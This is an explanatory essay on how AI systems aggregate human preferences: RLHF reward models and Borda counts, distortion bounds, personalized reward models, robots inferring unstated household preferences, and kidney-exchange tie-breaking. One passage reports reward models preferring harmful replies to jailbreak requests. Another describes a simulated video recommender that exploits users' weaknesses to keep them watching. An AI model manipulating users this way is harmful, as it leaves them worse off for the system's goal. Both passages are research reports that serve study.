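Companies that train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback already combine many people's preferences into one objective, though for a narrower purpose. They train a single reward model on everyone's pooled choices. The model's input is a request and an answer, without any record of who made each choice, why, or how much it mattered to that person.

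### A majority that hardly cares

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

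The example does not specify utilities, but invented ones can show how large the loss could be. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and every user always picks the answer they value more.

| | Utility to high-income users (80%) | Utility to low-income users (20%) | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General content** | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| **Grant information** | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

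Grant information is worth two and a half times as much as general content on average, but users prefer general content in four comparisons out of five. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore ranks general content higher, and collecting more comparisons from the same kinds of users would not change the order.

Income is the hidden context here. Students know their family's income and how badly they need the grant, so in this case the knowledge is missing because nobody asked for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count as hidden context the day of the week, the instructions given to annotators (the people who compare the answers), and random mistakes in judgement. Treating all of these alike simplifies the mathematics, but they call for different remedies, since a developer would want to average out the mistakes and keep the information about income.

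### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count. They define this as the average probability that an option wins against another drawn at random, when hidden context varies as it does in the population. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score regardless of the others. A small penalty on large scores ensures a single best fit.

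*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that the scores rank the options in the same order as their average win rates. When the formula fits the data as well as it can, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, an identity the survey traces to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings must match.

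Suppose 100 students compare essay advice, grant information and a list of deadlines. Sixty prefer essay advice to grant information, the other 40 prefer grant information, and all of them like the deadlines least. Essay advice wins 60% of its comparisons with grant information and all of its comparisons with the deadlines, an average of 80%. Grant information averages 70%, so essay advice ranks first.

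The forty students can change this result by lying. If they claim to like essay advice even less than the deadlines, its average drops to 60% and grant information comes first with 70%, even though sixty students still prefer essay advice. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. They infer this from the theorem and do not report any observed cases. An annotator would also need to guess how others will answer, and one person who judges a few pairs out of many thousands has little influence. But a coordinated group that misreported would add false information about its members' preferences to the data.

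The same percentages can arise without dishonesty if the third answer is a clumsier paraphrase of the grant information instead of the deadlines. All the students like the paraphrase less than the original, but the forty still prefer it to essay advice. With only the original two answers, essay advice beats grant information by 60% to 40%. Adding the paraphrase puts grant information first, by 70% to 60%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for chatbots, because language models produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though its designers still have to decide which answers count as similar.

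Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda counts and average utility give the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option's utility. The college example doesn't meet this condition because income changes the value of grant information by 10 and the value of general content by only 1. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. In the college example, if grant information were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same, but its average utility would be 0.4 and general content should come first.

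A reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so it cannot adjust each score separately as the theorem assumes. Its ranking can therefore be worse than a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of each answer, can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The fitting procedure fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, and weights that fit the more influential comparisons may put a unanimous pair in the wrong order.

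### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version, an answer has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair of answers cannot reveal the spread. An 80–20 split requires the fraction to equal 0.84, which could mean a gap of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 8.4 with a combined spread of 10. The method has to infer the spreads from many pairs. An answer that often loses to poor answers and often beats good ones probably has a wide spread.

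A statistic called r² then gives the share of the variation in utility across the whole dataset that the answers themselves account for. The method attributes the rest to hidden context. To test the method, the researchers used a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Annotators had been asked to pick the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers mixed the two halves and gave the model no label showing which instruction applied to each comparison. They also tried a categorical version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed list of utility values.

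| Training data | r², mean-and-spread version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the mixed data the lowest r², so the method can detect missing context, but it cannot identify that context. A low r² could equally come from two kinds of annotator or from people who often contradict themselves. The researchers knew the cause here because they had created it. The two versions' r² values also differ by 0.26 on the same helpfulness data, so a single value means little without another dataset for comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with wide spreads and work out the reason themselves.

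They also used the spreads to make a reward model more cautious. Jailbreaks are requests that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks. The categorical version did so for 32.1% when it scored answers by their average utility, but for 13.4% when it scored each answer near the bottom of its range. With the more cautious scoring, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

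Avoiding answers with wide spreads helps in this test because harmful replies tend to be the ones on which the two sets of instructions conflict. But it could hurt the low-income students. Their classmates' indifference to the grant also shows up as disagreement, so a chatbot that avoids such answers might mention the grant even less often.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad the outcome of pooled comparisons can get. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that for some population it achieves only half of the best.

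In the model, each user has her own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry formula based on them. A number β sets how consistently her choices follow her utilities. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the one she prefers 99.3% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, she picks it 62% of the time. People with weak preferences therefore contradict themselves more often, so the data contain some information about how strongly people feel.

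The college example shows how much this helps. Dividing its utilities by ten brings them into the required range, so grant information is worth 1 to low-income users and general content is worth 0.1 to everyone. At β = 5, high-income users choose general content only 62% of the time, while low-income users almost always choose grant information. Grant information therefore wins 50.1% of comparisons, up from 20% when everyone chose with perfect consistency. But this near-tie still doesn't reflect that grant information is worth two and a half times as much on average.

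Gölz and colleagues' proof uses almost the same population. They add many more answers that are just like general content, and adjust the size of the minority so that every pair splits exactly evenly. Nothing in the pooled data then distinguishes the one valuable answer from the rest, so any method can only guess. As the majority's preferences become weaker, the worst-case loss approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

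which is about 2.53 at β = 5. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion when there are many possible answers, even with an unlimited number of users. At β = 10, the bound rises to 5. More consistent choices make the problem worse because they conceal the difference between mild and strong preferences.

Standard training does not reach this limit, but an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does. Instead of using scores, it treats training as a game between two versions of the chatbot, in which the version whose answer people would prefer wins. The aim is a version that no rival beats more than half the time. This version may need to vary its answers. Suppose two thirds of users prefer essay advice to grant information, two thirds prefer grant information to the deadlines, and two thirds prefer the deadlines to essay advice. No set of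 scores can represent this cycle, but Nash learning would handle it by giving each answer a third of the time.

| Method | Distortion at β = 5 |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 |
| Standard training, if the chatbot may change freely | Between 2.53 and 6.42 |
| Standard training, if the chatbot must stay close to its starting model | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit, depending on which pairs people compare |

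Standard training does so badly in the last row because a reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, nearly every comparison involves an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. The chatbot must stay close to the starting model, so in practice it chooses between two other answers, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be this large when people compare answers that the starting model typically gives. The procedure Ouyang and colleagues described at OpenAI is closer to this open case, since annotators ranked the model's own answers.

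These are also worst cases, which real users may not resemble. A more favourable view of standard training may be emerging. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a paper from this year's International Conference on Machine Learning with the subtitle "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner". Nash learning doesn't help the students in the original example either. If general content beats grant information by 80 to 20, the version that no rival beats never mentions the grant.

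### Asking too little and combining badly

The distortion results separate two kinds of loss. The factor of 2.53 comes from asking users too little, because no way of combining one comparison per user avoids it. Any further loss under standard training comes from how it combines the answers, since Nash learning does better with the same data. In the first version of the college example, the whole loss comes from asking too little, because any reasonable rule for combining an 80–20 split between two options would favour general content.

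Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a 50–50 result. If each person judges two similar pairs, though, indifferent people will give matching answers about half the time, while people with strong preferences will nearly always do so. The survey describes proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in a population and their proportions, under certain conditions on how preferences vary. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can have a similar effect, and the time they take to decide may also show how strongly they feel.

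The extra question is useless if the developer discards the link between a person's two answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound of 2.53 still applies to standard training and Nash learning when every user makes several comparisons, because both methods use only the totals for each pair. Developers would have to record which answers came from the same person and use a method that uses this information. If the dataset lacks this record, the information is lost at the representing step.

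*The Sign Estimator*, a 2025 paper, keeps a single reward model but tries to make it rank answers by users' average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility result means that any such method must assume something about how utilities vary from person to person.

Average utility may also be the wrong target. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide what a chatbot says. A Borda count reduces that risk by favouring answers that most people find acceptable, and critics say it rewards blandness for the same reason. With better data, a developer could see how much different users would lose under each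 choice, but would still have to decide which choice to make.

### Learning several value systems

Developers can avoid some of these trade-offs by allowing more than one ranking. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tested this on 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller had chosen nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that the choices reflected three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. Their program divided the travellers into groups and gave each group its own weights for these values. It alternated between moving each traveller to the group whose weights best matched her choices and adjusting each group's weights to fit its members' choices.

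A single value system, based almost entirely on comfort, matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. Two systems matched 81.5% and three matched 84.5%. With three, the group that cared mostly about comfort had about 262 travellers, the one that cared mostly about time had 88, and the one that cared mostly about cost had 38. Going from one system to three added about one correct choice for every three travellers. More groups usually fit the choices better anyway, so this is weak evidence that the groups are real.

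The purposes of the trips are better evidence, because the program did not use them. Business travellers made up 23% of the time-saving group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were twice as common in the cost-saving group as overall. The program had recovered part of the hidden context from choices alone. However, the researchers chose the three values in advance, so a traveller who avoids a route because its station feels unsafe at night would still be placed in one of the three groups, and her reason would look like a preference for comfort or speed.

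Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let the number of groups depend on how far people are willing to compromise. They used data on 876 participants in a 2020 consultation about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Earlier researchers had estimated how each participant ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and protecting the landscape, and which values they thought relevant to each of six policies. Here, a software agent represents each participant. It moves gradually towards the positions of similar agents, while a pull towards its starting position limits how far it goes. Two agents stay linked only while the distance between their positions is within both agents' tolerance, and each linked group settles on a shared position.

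At the strictest tolerance, the participants formed 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser settings produced 8, 3 and 1 groups, and the researchers thought 8 gave the best balance. One of these groups most favoured making the municipality an energy provider for the whole country, while another ranked that policy last. A single agreement would have hidden this conflict. In a second test, on 36 countries in the European Values Study, the method produced 11, 2 or 1 groups. Each country counted as one participant, so averaging had already removed the disagreements within countries.

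Smaller groups reached positions closer to participants' own values than methods that impose a single agreement did. This is partly true by definition, because Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measure utility by how close the group's position is to the participant's own. They also set the tolerances from the distances between participants, without asking residents how much they would concede. Those tolerances determine whether the municipality appears to contain one community or 45. A municipality that needs a single energy plan must still choose between the groups, whereas a chatbot can give different users different answers.

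### Reward models for individuals

Personalized reward models try to predict what one user wants. Training a separate network for each person would take far more comparisons than most people will ever make. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers instead learn a small number of components that all users share, then estimate from a few of each person's choices how much each component matters to them.

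*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise individual preferences. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On meeting the user's own criteria, the answers that followed the list averaged more than 4.8 out of 5, and the others less than 1.5.

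A reward model passes an item if it prefers the answer that follows the user's list, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on the lifestyle questions, though it may have had an advantage because it had also written the answers. In the main test, the standard models received no information about the user, so their scores measure how well general good judgement can predict individual wishes. Some of their success probably also comes from differences in answer quality, because raters found the rejected answers slightly less helpful. Ma and colleagues report that adding a user's raw history to standard reward models made them less accurate, because their training had not prepared them for such input.

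They also tested four personalization methods against ordinary Bradley-Terry training, using the same base model throughout. Two of the methods beat ordinary training by 6 to 10 percentage points on lifestyle and society questions, but not on the arts. A third was only slightly better, and the fourth did no better than guessing. None of the four matched the best general-purpose models. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, since some personalized methods learn from several choices by the same person and this dataset had only one question per user. The test also covers only wishes that someone has written down as criteria, so a model could do well on it and still miss what a user recognises only when she sees it.

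Halpern and colleagues add that personalization can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe. Personalization also depends on which answers the chatbot has shown them. A low-income student could teach a personalized model that she wants to hear about the Pell Grant by making a few choices, but only if one of the answers she compares mentions the grant. If the chatbot has already learned from her richer classmates to leave it out, she may never see such an answer.

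## Household robots that infer unstated preferences

A chatbot's trainers learn only from choices they have set up. A household robot could learn from the choices people make at home all day without being asked. Someone who steers round a vase every morning shows that she wants it intact, though she might never think to say so. If robots can learn from such behaviour, they could pick up preferences that people have not stated, and perhaps some that they cannot put into words.

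### Working backwards from actions

Normally a programmer gives a robot a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and the robot looks for actions that collect the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a person's actions and estimating the reward function behind them. The procedure, adapted here from a template in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has five steps:

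1. Describe the person's surroundings, including the actions open to her and what each one leads to.
2. List the features she may care about, such as broken vases or distance walked, and give each a provisional weight.
3. Work out how somebody with those weights would behave.
4. Compare this with what she actually did, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the predictions fit.

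Predicting behaviour from weights requires a theory of how people turn wants into actions. If the program assumed that people always choose perfectly, a single mistake could lead it to rule out the person's true weights. Programs therefore usually assume noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value), where value is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Under this formula, people choose the better action more consistently when the difference in value is larger.

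### What an unbroken vase reveals

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that people have already arranged a house to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives, so the robot may not need to watch them to infer their preferences. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after she has been walking around the room for some time, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

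Their program looks for the weights θ that make the present state of the room, *s₀*, most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over every history that ends in s₀.

Each history is a sequence of actions Alice could have taken since some earlier moment, and its probability comes from assuming that she is noisily rational. To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on half of her walks across the room, and someone who does care breaks it on one walk in a hundred. After five walks, the vase has a 3% chance of being intact if she doesn't care and a 95% chance if she does. An intact vase is then about 30 times as likely if Alice cares, compared with about twice as likely after a single walk. The robot adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified and acts on the total.

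The researchers tested this against three simpler robots in small simulated rooms laid out on a grid. One robot only followed its instructions. Another also avoided changing anything in the room, and a third avoided actions that would make future states of the room unreachable.

| Test | What the robot has to work out | Instructions only | Avoids any change | Keeps options open | Infers from the room |
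|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vase** | Not to break it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **Toy train** | That the train may move but must not break | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| **Apples** | To pick apples, with no instruction at all | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| **Batteries** | To use up a battery to keep a train running | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| **Distant vase** | Not to break a vase Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

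The robot that avoided any change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the inferring robot saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, and went on picking. (The batteries row gives the harder of two versions, in which the instructions did not mention the train.)

In the last test, Alice's route never took her near the vase, so the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence about her wishes, and the robot walked straight through it. The robot did better when the researchers withheld Alice's starting point. It then considered other routes, on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and correctly inferred that she wanted it intact.

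The program also has to assume how long Alice has been at work. If the assumed time is too short, the program learns little from the room. If it is too long, the program still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants tasks done, because someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps would seem not to want apples much.

These demonstrations used very simple settings. The researchers gave the program an exact model of how each room worked and chose the features by hand, including the number of broken vases. A robot without that feature could not have learned to protect the vase. Shah and colleagues add that the inferred reward tends to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with almost any instruction, and suggest that the robot could ask Alice when the two clash. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) describes a successor that samples likely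 histories by working backwards from the present state, and acknowledges that information from that state cannot completely replace other ways of telling a robot what to do.

A room also shows evidence only of actions that leave a mark. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people have been deliberately walking around the carpet. In Alice's room, walking on the carpet left no trace, so the robot couldn't tell whether she minded. The hospital cleaner's habit of avoiding the canal path also leaves no trace on the path.

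### From a few examples to a rule

Nearly everyone wants their vases left intact, but preferences about where shirts go vary from person to person. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a user typed a few examples for a tidying robot, such as yellow shirts going in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarised the examples as a rule, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applied it to items the user had not mentioned. The user never has to state the rule, and may not have noticed that she follows one.

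The researchers wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each had two to five places to put things, with two examples for each place and two further objects to test the rule.

| What the prediction was based on | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| The most similar example, by the best of three measures | 83.7% |
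| The language model's summary | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Common sense did badly partly because the researchers deliberately included many different ways of sorting. The gain from summarising is more informative, because the same model, given the same examples, made fewer than half as many mistakes after it put the rule into words.

On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of 240 objects. The overhead camera found 92.5% of them, the robot recognised 95.5% of those, and it then handled 96.2% successfully. The language model chose the right place every time, so all the failures came from perception or handling. The study didn't test the system in anyone's own home. Forty people connected with the researchers' institutions compared placements by TidyBot and by the best similarity measure, and preferred TidyBot's in 46.9% of cases and the alternative in 19.1%. They were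 judging which placement fitted a list of someone else's preferences, so the study shows that the model could find the intended rule, but not that residents would be happy with where it put their own belongings.

### Household assistants in 2025 and 2026

Current language models are very good at following a stated household preference but much worse at inferring an unstated one. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model three records of a simulated person's housework and a vague instruction in an unfamiliar room, such as "prepare an apple". The model must infer from the records whether this person washes fruit first, or where she likes it put. The score is the number of actions one would have to add, remove or replace to correct the model's plan. The revised paper includes models from 2026.

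| | Plans straight from the records | States the preference first, then plans | Is told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where things go and how to handle them** | | | |
| GPT-5.5, from written logs | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| **What order to do things in** | | | |
| GPT-5.5, from written logs | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

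Stating the preference in words cut errors by roughly half or more, as it had for TidyBot. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is discovering preferences. Their figures support this for placement and handling, where errors almost vanish when the model is given the preference. The support is weaker for the order of tasks, which accounts for most of the errors that remain. Each of the benchmark's 290 preferences has a description, such as "store perishables in the fridge", so the benchmark omits consistent habits that no short sentence describes. Those are the habits for which watching a person should have the greatest advantage over asking.

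A robot can also fail to use knowledge it has already stored. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested simulated robots that had records of earlier tasks for the same user. GPT-4o completed 95.0% of tasks when given full instructions, 85.1% when the instruction relied on one earlier record ("my favourite mug"), and 63.9% when the instruction relied on two. The software always gave the model the relevant records, so the drop came from how the model acted on them. Models handled facts about single objects well but routines poorly, often following what people generally do instead of the user's own routine. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may use such records better.

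Some designers have gone back to having robots ask users about their preferences, but at a better moment. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *EgoAsk* that a robot can recognise a mug by looking, but can't tell whose it is or what its owner drinks from it. In their system, the user wears smart glasses that show the robot what she sees. While she pours coffee, the robot checks what it doesn't yet know about the mug and asks one question out loud.

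Eighteen people tidied a simulated home and tried three ways of teaching the robot, which were answering its questions during the task, answering them afterwards, and teaching it unprompted. Eleven ranked answering questions during the task first. Participants found it easier to keep track of what information the robot still lacked when it asked the questions, and easier to answer with the object in front of them. Some disliked the interruptions, though, and overall workload didn't differ significantly. The comparison covered how people experienced teaching the robot, not how well it would serve them afterwards.

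Residents can also combine showing and telling. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), a resident shows a robot how to pack, corrects it, and leaves it to apply the preference to a new arrangement. Twelve people each tried this with a human expert and with a voice agent as the go-between. With a voice agent, no expert has to be present, but what a resident tells the agent may be incomplete or ambiguous.

A robot also has to decide when to rely on what it has learned about a person. The search method in *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) relies on general habits for objects that most people keep in the same place, and gives more weight to a resident's traits for objects whose place varies from person to person. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) trains a program to recognise when the user would want an object left alone.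 A language model generated its test homes and users, and most of the other evidence also comes from simulations. Robots can now follow a wide range of personal rules, but researchers have not yet shown that a robot placed in a family's home can learn the family's unspoken rules by watching.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes that people arrange their belongings according to practicality, habit, what goes together, and common sense. A cup that always stands by the sink could be there for any of these reasons, and better cameras or longer observation would not show a robot which one. If the cup is there out of habit, its owner might be glad to see it moved.

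Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which is how she turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her policy *π*, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

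p(R) = π.

Even a robot that observed Alice perfectly would learn only *π*. At least three very different explanations fit any policy exactly:

| | What Alice wants | How she chooses | How a robot would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfectly rational** | To do exactly what she does | Takes the best action for her goals | Preserve all her habits, including her mistakes |
| **Perfectly anti-rational** | The opposite of what she does | Takes the worst action for her goals | Break the vase |
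| **No goals** | Nothing | Would act the same way whatever she wanted | Nothing it did would matter to her |

All three predict that Alice walks round the vase. Her policy already covers every situation, so watching her elsewhere cannot rule any of them out. A sensible account of her biases and wishes can also be reversed without changing the behaviour it predicts. If −*p* is the planner that does for any reward what *p* would do for its opposite, then −*p* combined with −*R* produces the same behaviour as *p* combined with *R*.

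Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and argue that this doesn't help:

- Any explanation yields the policy in one short extra step, by applying the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.
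- The three explanations in the table need only a few lines of code in addition to the policy, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.
- A sensible account also has to say which of Alice's actions are mistakes, and how large each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the program longer.

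Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore favour the absurd ones. It also cannot distinguish *R* from −*R*, since two minus signs add almost nothing to the length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd explanations and the minus signs for any reasonable programming language. They give informal arguments that a sensible explanation must be longer, but call this claim a conjecture.

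### What researchers assume about people

The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want or how they go wrong that nobody could derive from behaviour. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it kept the robot in Alice's house from inferring that she might be trying to break her vase and failing. The assumption works well if people's mistakes are random. But suppose Alice means to lock her bicycle at night and forgets nine times out of ten. Noisy rationality then gives leaving it unlocked a score 2.2 higher than locking it, and another year of observation only increases the program's confidence in that ranking.

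Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. This can correct the biases they have thought of. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples of the many other assumptions a robot would need, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, or that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a full list would be too complex to write out by hand. Language models may already have absorbed many such assumptions from text in which people explain one another's behaviour, but they would also have absorbed common misjudgements about people who behave unusually.

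The theorem still applies if the robot asks Alice what she wants, because her policy includes everything she would say. The robot also has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That is much safer than assuming they mostly do what they intend, at least for simple matters such as a bicycle lock. It is less safe for the bets in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, where people sincerely gave contradictory answers.

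People routinely understand one another despite the theorem, and nobody is likely to build a robot that infers that Alice wants broken vases. A few broad assumptions rule out such absurd explanations. The hard cases are those where two reasonable observers would disagree about whether a person is making a mistake. In those cases, the robot will apply whatever its designers assumed.

Separating people's wishes from their mistakes also carries a risk, because a program with a model of someone's weaknesses can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video service designed to get users to watch videos to the end. A version that modeled both a user's tastes and her weaknesses succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 46% for one that always picked the video she would like best. The first version left users worse off than if they had done something else, while the second left them better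 off. The sizes of these effects depend on formulas the researchers chose, but the conflict between keeping users watching and benefiting them would arise for any company that profits from attention.

### Choices people never had

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from what people choose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers whether AI should serve these preferences and raises several objections. One is that choices are informative only about situations people actually meet, so they tell a robot little about rare ones such as emergencies, which may matter most. For example, a robot that has watched a family for two years may know where they keep their spoons but not whom to carry out of a fire first.

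People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and some want to control or hurt others. In a shared home, a robot that served every revealed preference might help one resident monitor another. Gabriel considers having AI follow the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. But somebody would then have to correct the observed preferences, which would again require normative assumptions as well as observation.

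Gabriel also raises an objection from the economist Amartya Sen, that people adapt to bad circumstances and come to want less. Behaviour shaped by bad options can mislead a robot in two ways. A tenant may keep her food in her bedroom because her flatmates steal it from the kitchen. A robot that has learned this habit might still carry her groceries to the bedroom after she moves into a flat of her own, but it could correct the mistake by asking her one question. Someone who has lived for ten years with a single working ring on the cooker may sincerely say that she prefers meals made in one pot. The robot could not learn otherwise by watching or asking her, and she may not find out herself until someone mends the cooker.

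## Deciding who gets a kidney

Almost nobody outside a hospital has to choose which of two strangers will receive a kidney, so researchers cannot infer from behaviour how the public would choose. If they want an allocation algorithm to follow the public's values, they have to ask people, usually about invented patients.

Many kidney patients have a friend or relative who would donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, the donor in one such pair gives a kidney to the patient in another, whose own donor gives one in return. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to pick the swaps, because there are far too many combinations for a person to search. Sometimes several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich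 Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can trade with only one of the other two, so one type B patient misses out. Which one depends on details of the software, unless somebody supplies a rule for breaking the tie.

### From a survey to a tie-breaking rule

In most kidney exchanges, a committee sets weights that favour some patients over others. Freedman and colleagues tried to derive such weights from the public's judgements. They first asked 100 people online to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally should consider and four that it should not. Eighty people named age as something to consider, 53 named health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, and 44 named general health. The researchers kept these three attributes and dropped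 the rest, including dependents, which 18 people had named.

The open question kept the researchers from imposing their own list, but participants gave only the answers that came to mind. Nine mentioned criminal records unprompted, and Freedman and colleagues note that perhaps 30 would have said yes if asked about them directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably increased the number of participants who named it.

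The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, and the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the resulting 8,092 comparisons. The formula gives each profile a score, and the chance that someone picks one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

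| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **30, rarely drinks, healthy** | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| **30, rarely drinks, past cancer** | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| **30, drinks heavily, healthy** | About 63% | 0.103 |
| **70, rarely drinks, healthy** | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| **30, drinks heavily, past cancer** | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| **70, rarely drinks, past cancer** | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| **70, drinks heavily, healthy** | 23.6% | 0.011 |
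| **70, drinks heavily, past cancer** | 6.4% | 0.003 |

According to these scores, a participant would choose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks over an otherwise similar patient who once had cancer about 81% of the time. That doesn't mean saving the healthy patient is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether one high-scoring patient should outweigh two low-scoring ones. They therefore used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that achieved the maximum number of transplants.

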